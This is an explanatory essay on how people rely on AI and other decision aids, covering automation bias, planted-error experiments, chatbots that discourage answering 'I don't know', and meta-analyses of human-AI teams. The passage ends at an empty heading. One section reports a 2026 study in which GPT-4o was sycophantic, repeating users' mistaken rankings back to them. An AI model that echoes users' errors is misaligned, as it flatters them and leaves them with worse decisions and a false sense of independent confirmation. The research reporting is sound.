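People often judge an adviser by how fluent and confident they sound. This can work reasonably well with human advisers, who tend to hesitate when they know little about a subject. A language model can write equally polished sentences whether its answer is right or wrong, and when it does, readers can't use the polish to judge accuracy. The next section covers experiments from 2026 in which tools stated their confidence or answered "I don't know".

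Numbers can give a similar impression of certainty. In 1985, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* analysed expert systems, programs that used rules from human experts to offer diagnoses or other solutions. Many attached likelihood scores to their answers. Often these scores only ranked the possibilities, so an answer scored 0.8 was more likely than one scored 0.4, but not necessarily twice as likely. Because the programs displayed the scores like ordinary measurements, users could easily think they were more precise than they were.

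Woods was more concerned about who was responsible for the decision. Someone who refers a problem to a human specialist usually hands over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. With an expert system, the user keeps the responsibility but may have little real authority, because the only practical choices are to accept or reject the program's answer. Woods warned that these users might reject every answer, or might never override the program if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

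A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an employer penalises a wrong override five times as heavily as a wrong decision that followed the program. If r is the probability that the program is wrong, an employee who wants to avoid penalties should override it only when

r × 1 > (1 − r) × 5,

which means that r must be greater than 5/6. She should follow advice that she believes is 80% likely to be wrong. She doesn't over-trust the program at all, and a course on its limitations would not change what she does. She also has no reason to check its answers unless a check could make her more than 83% sure that it was wrong.

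Checking may also be harder than designers expect. Woods quotes an account of circuit-design software that leaves only the last five wires to an engineer. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. Some commercial developers told Woods they were reluctant to let their programs explain their answers because competitors might learn from the explanations. Woods was mostly reasoning about a hypothetical system rather than reporting an experiment, but he pointed out that companies were asking users to filter out wrong answers before anyone knew how well people could do it.

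### Tools that repeat the user's own view

A user can easily check a tool by seeing whether it agrees with her own answer, but this works only if the tool reached its answer independently. Suppose she is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and an independent tool is right about 70%. They are both right 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 42/54, or 78%, of cases. Now suppose the tool repeats her answer half the time and answers independently otherwise. They are both right in 51% of cases and both wrong in 26%, so when they agree, they are right only 66% of the time. A user who doesn't know about the repetition will think agreement makes her 78% likely to be right.

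Language models sometimes repeat users' views, which researchers call sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this in 60 people with little experience of chatbots. In each of four imagined survival scenarios, participants ranked items by usefulness, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then gave a final ranking. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 against experts' rankings, giving most weight to the items at the top.

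People who started with worse rankings received worse advice from the model. First rankings included an average of 2.2 items that were not on the experts' list, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the model's recommendations. Final rankings were also worse when the model repeated more of the user's errors. The difference between repeating none and repeating all of them was about 0.09 points on the scale.

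These results are preliminary, and they don't prove that the model copied the errors. The researchers did not randomly vary the users' first rankings, and some scenarios may have misled both the users and the model. Their analysis of advice quality, as described, did not adjust for the scenario. No group revised its rankings without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the conversations left people worse off than further thought on their own would have.

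Koyuturk and colleagues also trained some participants to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask the model for criticism and evidence. Compared with general training in writing prompts, this made the model much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, but it did not significantly reduce the share of wrong items that the model repeated. A language model predicts each word partly from the text it has already seen, so mentioning an item can make the model more likely to mention it again. The researchers therefore suggest that repetition may not always come from training a model to please people.

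A user who states her opinion first may not get the independent second opinion she wanted. She may then stop checking because the tool agrees with her.

### When not checking makes sense

Nobody checks everything, and someone who did would get little benefit from a tool. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

chance that the tool is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

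Suppose a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, and a two-minute check catches 80% of its errors. If an undetected error takes 100 minutes to fix, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes, so the user is better off accepting the tool's answer without checking. If an error takes 1,000 minutes to fix, a check saves eight minutes on average and is well worth making. Checking breaks even when an error takes 250 minutes to fix.

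The engineering psychologist Neville Moray used similar reasoning to criticise research on complacency. He argued that missing a failure doesn't show that an operator was complacent, since even someone who divided their attention perfectly between several tasks would sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would look. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when it isn't the right one. How someone uses a computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the program's design, and their errors may come from a complicated attempt to decide under uncertainty.

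This could explain the flight-simulation results. Participants had other tasks to do, and a routine with constant reliability was more predictable than one whose reliability kept changing, so it may have been sensible to watch the constant routine less closely.

But this argument depends on the user knowing the tool's error rate, and she may not have enough evidence to estimate it. In the example with a 1,000-minute error, checking is worthwhile unless it would catch errors in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Finding no errors in 100 answers is consistent with a rate of almost 3%, though it might make her feel safe to stop checking. She would need about 1,500 checks without an error to rule out rates above 0.2% with 95% confidence. Once she stops checking, she also may not notice if the tool gets worse.

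The person who saves time by not checking a tool's output may not be the one harmed by its errors. Skipping a two-minute check can be rational for a benefits clerk because it saves her time, even though an applicant may lose a month's income if the tool is wrong.

### Telling rational delegation from over-trust

Counting how often people accept wrong advice can't show which explanation is right. Suppose that the tool that is wrong in ten of every 1,000 cases makes five of those errors among 50 unusual cases that the user can recognise. An undetected error again loses the user 100 minutes. Checking an unusual case saves eight minutes on average, while checking a routine case saves less than half a minute, so the best policy is to check only the unusual cases. The user will then catch four of the ten errors and accept the other six. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report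 that the user accepted 60% of the wrong advice, even though she had made the best use of her time.

A more informative experiment would separately vary how often the tool is wrong, how serious an error is and how long a check takes. The researchers would also ask participants how often they think the tool is wrong. People who delegate rationally should give estimates that fit what they have seen of the tool, and should check more when errors are more serious or checks are quicker. People who over-trust the tool will underestimate its error rate, and may check as much as would be sensible if their estimate were right. If people know the error rate and agree that they ought to check, but still don't, the problem is more likely to be a lapse of attention. Showing users the tool's true error rate should help those who over-trust it, but do much less for those whose attention lapses.

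The experiments in this section support different explanations. The flight simulation fits both rational delegation and lapses of attention, because its main result is a detection rate, which alone doesn't show how much monitoring would have been best. The fault-tree study is much harder to explain as rational delegation. The researchers asked participants directly how much the diagram had left out, so they weren't skipping a check to save time, yet their answers were still far too low. The what-if experiments also point to mistaken beliefs, since participants credited the tool with an improvement it had not produced.

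## What happens in experiments when the tool is wrong?

At work, people often don't know which of a tool's answers were wrong, or what they would have decided without it. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors in the tool's answers and comparing people who have the tool with people who don't.

### A monitor that failed on 12 events in 100

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. Aviation Today (2000) described the study as the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The students steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed others when a gauge moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and displayed an instruction. The researchers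 told this half that the monitor was highly reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

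The paper's abstract reports that students without the monitor outperformed those with it. They did so on the events where the monitor failed, but not over the flights as a whole. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of students and the same error rates. It also gives the results for the other 88 events.

| Average number of correct responses | With the monitor | Without the monitor |
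|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two figures in its column from the total.) With the monitor, users gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six, so on average they did better. But this comparison treats every event as equally important. If the 12 events on which the monitor failed had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as the others, its users would have been worse off.

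The table may also overstate the losses a little, because the researchers counted any response to the unannounced events as correct, even if the student pressed the wrong button. This may partly explain why students without the monitor did so much better on those six events than on the ordinary 88.

On average, the students with the monitor estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. As a group, they therefore over-relied on the monitor without over-trusting it. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

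Professional pilots, like students, can make commission errors. Aviation Today also describes a study in which pilots flying a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. This result doesn't show whether the alert system helped or harmed them overall.

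### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

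In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The chatbot was wrong about half the time.

People working alone were right on 45.8% of questions. Those with access to the chatbot were right on 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of about 25 points, and on 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of about 14 points. These figures cover all the questions, although participants with access opened the chatbot on only slightly more than half of them.

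Shaw and Nave also report that people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, but this figure covers only the questions on which they opened it. Across all the questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, people saw that answer and followed it about 42% of the time. Consulting the chatbot therefore had a larger effect than the headline figures suggest. If participants who left it closed did as well as the people working alone, those who opened it were right about 92% of the time when it was right and 19% when it was wrong.

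The 80% also overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Many people who "followed" it would probably have made the same mistake without it.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave say participants showed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they inferred the lack of scrutiny mostly from people's answers, and someone who checks a plausible explanation but misses the flaw gives the same answer as someone who never checks.

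In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy was 33% on a question without the chatbot and 39% on questions with it, compared with 47% and 52% for participants without a time limit. In the third experiment, some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

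### How often must the chatbot be right?

Shaw and Nave emphasise the drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. But the gain when it was right was larger, and from the two one can calculate how reliable a chatbot must be to help on average. If p is the share of questions it answers correctly, access raises accuracy when

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 15/40, or 37.5%. The chatbot in the first experiment was right about half the time, so it should have helped, and it did. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, five points higher than people achieved alone.

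This calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same whatever the chatbot's reliability. But people who expect a chatbot to be right 95% of the time may open it more often and check it less, which would increase both. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, and assumes that the chatbot is no more likely to be wrong on questions that people would get right by themselves. Shaw and Nave could make sure of this last point by choosing the errors at random, but it may not hold elsewhere.

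The break-even point also depends on how accurate people are without the tool. Someone who always follows a tool needs it to be at least as accurate as they are without it, which here would mean 46%. The participants broke even at a lower tool accuracy because they rejected some of its wrong answers.

The third experiment shows how quickly the figure can change.

| | Unaided accuracy | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even reliability |
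|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

(The first row gives 36% rather than 37.5% because it uses unrounded effects.) With payment and feedback, people used the chatbot more carefully, but their unaided accuracy rose even more than their accuracy with it. A chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them, as they averaged 63% with it and 64% without it. This experiment's unaided figures come from only one question per person, so each could be off by about six points, and the break-even figures are rough.

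By the same calculation, the monitor in the flight simulation had to be right on about 80% of events to help, because it raised accuracy by about 13 points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. It was right on 88%. The students needed a much more reliable tool because they could do most of the job themselves by looking at the gauges.

### Questions that people could decline to answer

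In the experiments so far, participants couldn't score any better by admitting that they didn't know. In many real decisions, admitting it is the best option available. A pharmacist who is unsure about a dose can call the doctor, and an investor who doesn't understand a fund can leave it alone.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants who could ask the model directly declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those without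 it. In the second, participants who could see recordings of the model's wrong answers declined 3%, compared with 44% for those who couldn't.

The remaining three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, also measured how often people were right. In each, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People chose whether to see the AI's answer in Studies 2 and 3, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically beside every question.

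| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, without payment, wrong advice raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. About half of this increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the rest came from people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

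Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the AI, their confidence averaged about 30 and 28% of their answers were correct, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI, their confidence averaged about 76, but only 10% of their answers were correct.

Payment made people more careful. In Study 2, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment also made people with the AI more accurate in all three studies. It had little effect on how often they declined to answer in Study 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once. In Study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question, paid participants with the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% for unpaid participants.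 That was still far below the 41% among paid participants without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of the weakening. At the rates in Study 2, a paid participant would have lost an average of about eight cents over the six questions without the AI, and about 38 cents with its wrong advice. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

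In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without a request, and the effects were about as large as when people had asked for it. This addresses the possible objection that only people who wanted an easy answer had asked the AI. The result matters for search engines and office software that show AI-generated answers before users ask for them.

The marking rules may have exaggerated the fall in accuracy. For the question about the vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as well as the exact model. Someone working alone could get credit for this vague guess, while someone who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, presumably could not. For a question about the colour of a turtle, the researchers accepted green, brown or blue. Some of the "correct" unaided answers may therefore have involved little knowledge, but the marking rules don't affect the results on declining.

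Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing this. Nobody told them how often the AI was wrong, and they had probably seen chatbots answer many questions about films correctly. Someone who thinks her own answer has a 30% chance of being right can reasonably prefer the answer of any tool she believes does better. The confidence ratings are stronger evidence of over-trust, since people with the AI believed they were right about three quarters of the time.

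### When resisting bad advice means losing good advice

If people accept too much wrong advice, it may seem that they should be more stubborn. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, offers some evidence against this. The paper reanalyses data from five earlier studies with 1,074 people in total. Its main measures for a single decision use only the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. B⁻ is the share of these cases that people got right before seeing the advice, CP⁻ is the share they got right afterwards, and Δ⁻ is the difference:

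Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻.

In one study, 244 people without special expertise each made 24 judgements about art. In another, 223 people with an average of about 15 years' experience in dermatology each made 24 judgements in that field. In both studies the AI's advice was wrong in five cases.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice (B⁻) | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice (CP⁻) | 34% | 44% |
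| Change (Δ⁻) | −17 points | −7 points |
| First answer right, kept despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| First answer wrong, corrected after right advice | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group lost less when the advice was wrong, but it also corrected fewer of its own errors when the advice was right. The two groups differ in too many ways to show that expertise was the reason. But the same pattern appeared among individuals in the art study. People who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). If people had differed only in how well they judged art, we would expect the better judges to do better on both. The relationship was weaker in dermatology, and five cases per person are too few to measure precisely how well anyone resists wrong advice.

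Suppose two people each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right before seeing an AI's answers. When the AI disagrees with them, one changes her answer 20% of the time and the other 80%, whether or not the AI is right.

| | 5 cases with wrong advice | 19 cases with right advice | All 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her answer 20% of the time | 40% right | 60% right | 56% right |
| Changes her answer 80% of the time | 10% right | 90% right | 73% right |

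Suppose neither of two people can tell right advice from wrong, but one is harder to persuade. A test that used only wrong advice would favour that person, even if the other makes better decisions overall. Liu therefore recommends that researchers report how people perform with good advice as well as bad.

The advice in the two real studies may well have helped people on average. Suppose participants' first answers were right about as often in the 19 other cases as in the five with wrong advice, and right advice never led anyone to abandon a right answer. The figures above would then give an average gain of about eight points in art and two in dermatology. The gains would be smaller if the 19 cases were easier, because people would have had fewer errors to correct.

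Wrong advice does not always do much damage. In a third study that Liu reanalysed, 258 people planned trips, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy only from 47% to 46%. Accuracy varied widely between easier and harder versions of the task, but most of this variation existed before people saw the advice. A researcher who recorded only the final answers could have blamed the AI for mistakes people would have made anyway.

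### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

A sceptic could object that any tool will look harmful if researchers make it fail often enough. The advice was wrong on 12% of events in the flight simulation, about half of the puzzles, nearly all the film questions and 21% of the art and dermatology cases. These rates don't measure how often tools are wrong in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure the overall accuracy of AI assistants. When they put their film questions to three newer models, all three failed on the vehicle but were often right about the rest.

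The objection is correct about how often people are harmed. These experiments measure what a wrong answer does to the person who receives it, and the average effect of having the tool also depends on how often that happens. With the effects from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by

0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15 = 23 points.

But changing the error rate in this way assumes that a rare error does the same damage as a common one, and it may do more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who found out after each question whether they had been right rejected wrong advice twice as often as people who didn't, although they also had money at stake. In another study in Liu's paper, participants chose chess moves with an AI whose advice, for one group, dropped from 80% right to 20% right after the twentieth of 30 decisions. This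 group chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. (The 70% was with good advice, so the fall doesn't show that people ended up worse than they would have been alone.) Someone whose tool fails once a month has much less chance to adjust than people who see many errors in a short time, and may have stopped checking by the time it fails.

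Even so, rare errors would have to be extremely damaging to cancel out the gain on puzzles like Shaw and Nave's. If every wrong answer from a chatbot reduced people's accuracy from 46% to zero, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would still raise average accuracy by about 21 points, because people working alone got most of the puzzles wrong. But someone who is already right 97% of the time would lose two points by always following the same chatbot.

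Planted errors can also be different from the ones tools usually make. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people already found tempting. A chatbot's natural mistakes may be easier to spot, or harder if the user knows nothing about the subject. To find out how often people end up worse off, researchers need to study tools that make their usual errors on the cases users normally face.

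## Do decision aids help or harm on average?

In the main meta-analyses of AI assistance, people usually did better with AI help than without it, but often worse than the AI alone. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate what tools do in general, because a single experiment shows only what one tool did for particular people on one task.

### Two comparisons from the same experiments

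Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 results in total.

The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between individual scores:

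g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores.

A small correction then removes a bias that arises in small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.64 in favour of people with AI would mean they average 76.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

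On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

Press accounts often report only the negative figure and misstate what it compares. The figure compares human-AI combinations with whichever of the two does better alone. Martech Zone's *Human-AI Teams Perform Worse Than Either Alone*, an article for marketers, states that combining humans and AI "produces worse outcomes than either working alone". If that were true, people would on average do better without AI, but the meta-analysis found that they do better with it.

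The original paper may have contributed to the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues write in their discussion that the combinations did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", although they report in the next paragraph that the combinations did better than people alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from the researchers' university, gives both comparisons correctly.

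Expecting a person using a tool to match the better of the two working alone is also a demanding standard. Even if the person and the tool are equally good, one will often score higher by chance in a particular experiment, and the combination then has to match that higher score.

### When the person is better and when the tool is

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI made better decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same across different tasks.

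| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the fake-review task, people using the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone but 14 points higher than people alone. On the bird task, they did better than either alone. The same pattern held across the whole set of experiments, with the combination beating people alone by 0.46 where people were the better deciders and falling short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

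People gained from AI both in the experiments where the AI was better and in those where people were better. Where the AI was better, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.74. Where people were better, "the better of the two" was the person, so the 0.46 was also a gain over people alone. The gain was larger in the first group, even though the combination fell short of the AI there, so that shortfall doesn't show that a tool harms people who are less accurate than it is.

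Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. The accuracies in the table fit this idea. Someone who followed the AI on 78% of the hotel reviews, chosen at random, and used their own judgement on the rest would be right in

0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% = 69%

of cases. The participants may have done something cleverer, but they could have reached 69% with no advice discrimination at all. Random mixing can't explain the bird result, because it always gives a figure between the two accuracies, and 90% is above both. People must have sorted right advice from wrong to some extent, or used the advice to improve their own answers.

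The type of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Most decision aids are for the first kind of task, which supplied about 85% of the results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

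### What an average can hide

Some tools could leave people worse off even though the average gain is 0.64. The narrow confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual results varied far more than chance would explain. If, for illustration, the true effects of different tools followed a bell curve around 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one tool in ten would leave its users worse off. Each experiment's result is also an average, so it can hide losses too.

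The experiments also tended to use the researchers' own tasks and software, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. They all came out before July 2023, so most of the tools were classifiers and other predictive systems that are older and narrower than today's language models.

Participants had little chance to learn how good the tools were. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave feedback in any condition. People with AI did slightly better than the better of the person alone or the AI alone when they got feedback (0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't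 (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The figure was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the tool was right. No study in the set varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. If a lack of feedback does make laboratory results look worse, it may also affect results in workplaces, where feedback is often missing too.

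### Do language models change the result?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35.

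Both results were close to the earlier ones, even though the tools had changed a great deal. The newer results are less reassuring for skilled users. People gained a lot from the AI when it was stronger than they were, but the researchers found no similarly large gain when the person was stronger. In the earlier analysis, people stronger than the AI had gained 0.46.

These figures need some caution. They mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they don't measure only how well people decide. Gains were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors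 in the averages, spreads or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent checks are still necessary.

A single field may have very little evidence to average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, the average gain was about five points out of 100. But the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital could not tell from this whether the next tool it bought would help.

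### Tools that make their own mistakes

Two studies from 2026 show more directly how gains and losses add up when researchers leave a tool's mistakes alone.

The first concerns debt collection in Los Angeles. When somebody doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. Court staff have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that uses a language model to check seven requirements and cites the passages behind each recommendation. They trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool.

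Students with the tool judged 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. The tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students with it may have been slightly more accurate than the tool, though the difference could be due to chance.

Worledge and colleagues also compared how the two groups handled the same cases. Students with the tool sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that an unaided student had judged correctly, but more often they accepted a right recommendation on a case that an unaided student had got wrong. They rejected most of the tool's wrong recommendations.

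Accuracy doesn't show who benefited, because most cases had no defect and much of the gain came from raising fewer false objections. The person being sued needs the reviewer to catch faulty claims. Each group did 18 reviews of cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed. Unaided students caught the problem in 11 and students with the tool in 17. In 11 reviews of cases with defects serious enough to block the judgment, unaided students caught eight and students with the tool caught nine. In 19 reviews of cases with a problem in the debtor's address, unaided students caught 13 and students with the tool caught 12. These numbers are small, but the address results show how a tool may raise accuracy on a requirement (here from 85% to 92%) without reducing the errors that matter most to the person being sued.

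The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so the unaided group probably did better than busy court staff would. But court staff have far more experience with these cases and might use the tool differently after months of working with it.

The other study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), ran quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have given 59%, and always picking a correct one when there was one would have given 78%, so the teams achieved complementarity.

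The AI systems made their own mistakes, but the question writers had looked for questions that people and AI found hard in different ways. This probably made people and AI together look better than they would on ordinary questions. The players were also enthusiasts with a strong interest in winning.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped and were misled in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. Both rates are low partly because of which cases the researchers counted. In 604 of the 666 cases that a team first had right, at least one AI agreed with it, so there was little pressure to change. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer in eight of 62 cases (13%). Missed help was similarly concentrated in the 31 cases where one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of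 those cases.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

The quiz percentages correspond to about 39 cases of missed help and 11 of misleading advice. Each case ended in a wrong answer worth the same number of points, so the teams lost about three and a half times as many points through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

Giving up right answers can directly leave people worse off than they would be unaided, while rejecting good advice does so only if reading it took time or attention they needed. Under-reliance therefore seldom explains why people do worse with a tool than without it, but it can explain why a good tool helps so little. The loss can be just as serious. If a doctor dismisses a correct warning, it doesn't help the patient that the doctor would also have missed the problem without the tool.

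People often ignore good decision aids. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe an accurate formula for predicting heart disease in emergency patients. Once it became optional, doctors in the department that had tested it used it for only 2.8% of patients.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one form of this reluctance "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

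Losing trust after an error can be justified. In another part of the quiz, AI systems could answer on a team's behalf, but a wrong answer given too early incurred a penalty. Teams could mute the systems. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team muted it at once. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI systems than they would have if they had left them on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points the AI would have won.

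People also neglect tools because they are overconfident. Sieck and Arkes asked students to predict whether real survey respondents thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The students saw five facts about each respondent, such as age and religious attendance. Some students could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and knew it had been right about 77% of the people whose data were used to build it.

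In the first experiment, students who had the button clicked it in only 30% to 43% of cases. They were right 65% of the time, compared with about 62% for students without it, while the equation was right about 74% of the time on new cases. The tool helped, but students got only about a quarter of the gain they would have got by always following it. Afterwards, they thought they had been right in at least half of the cases where they disagreed with the equation, but they had been right in only about a quarter.

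Telling students the right answer after each of 120 practice cases did not make them less overconfident or more willing to use the equation. In a later experiment, the researchers showed some students how their average confidence compared with their accuracy, and made them answer questions about the gap from memory. These students then looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others, and were right 68% of the time rather than 64%. This complicates Berger and colleagues' argument, because feedback on individual cases may not be enough if people don't use it to work out how accurate they are overall.

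### Why acceptance rates differ so much

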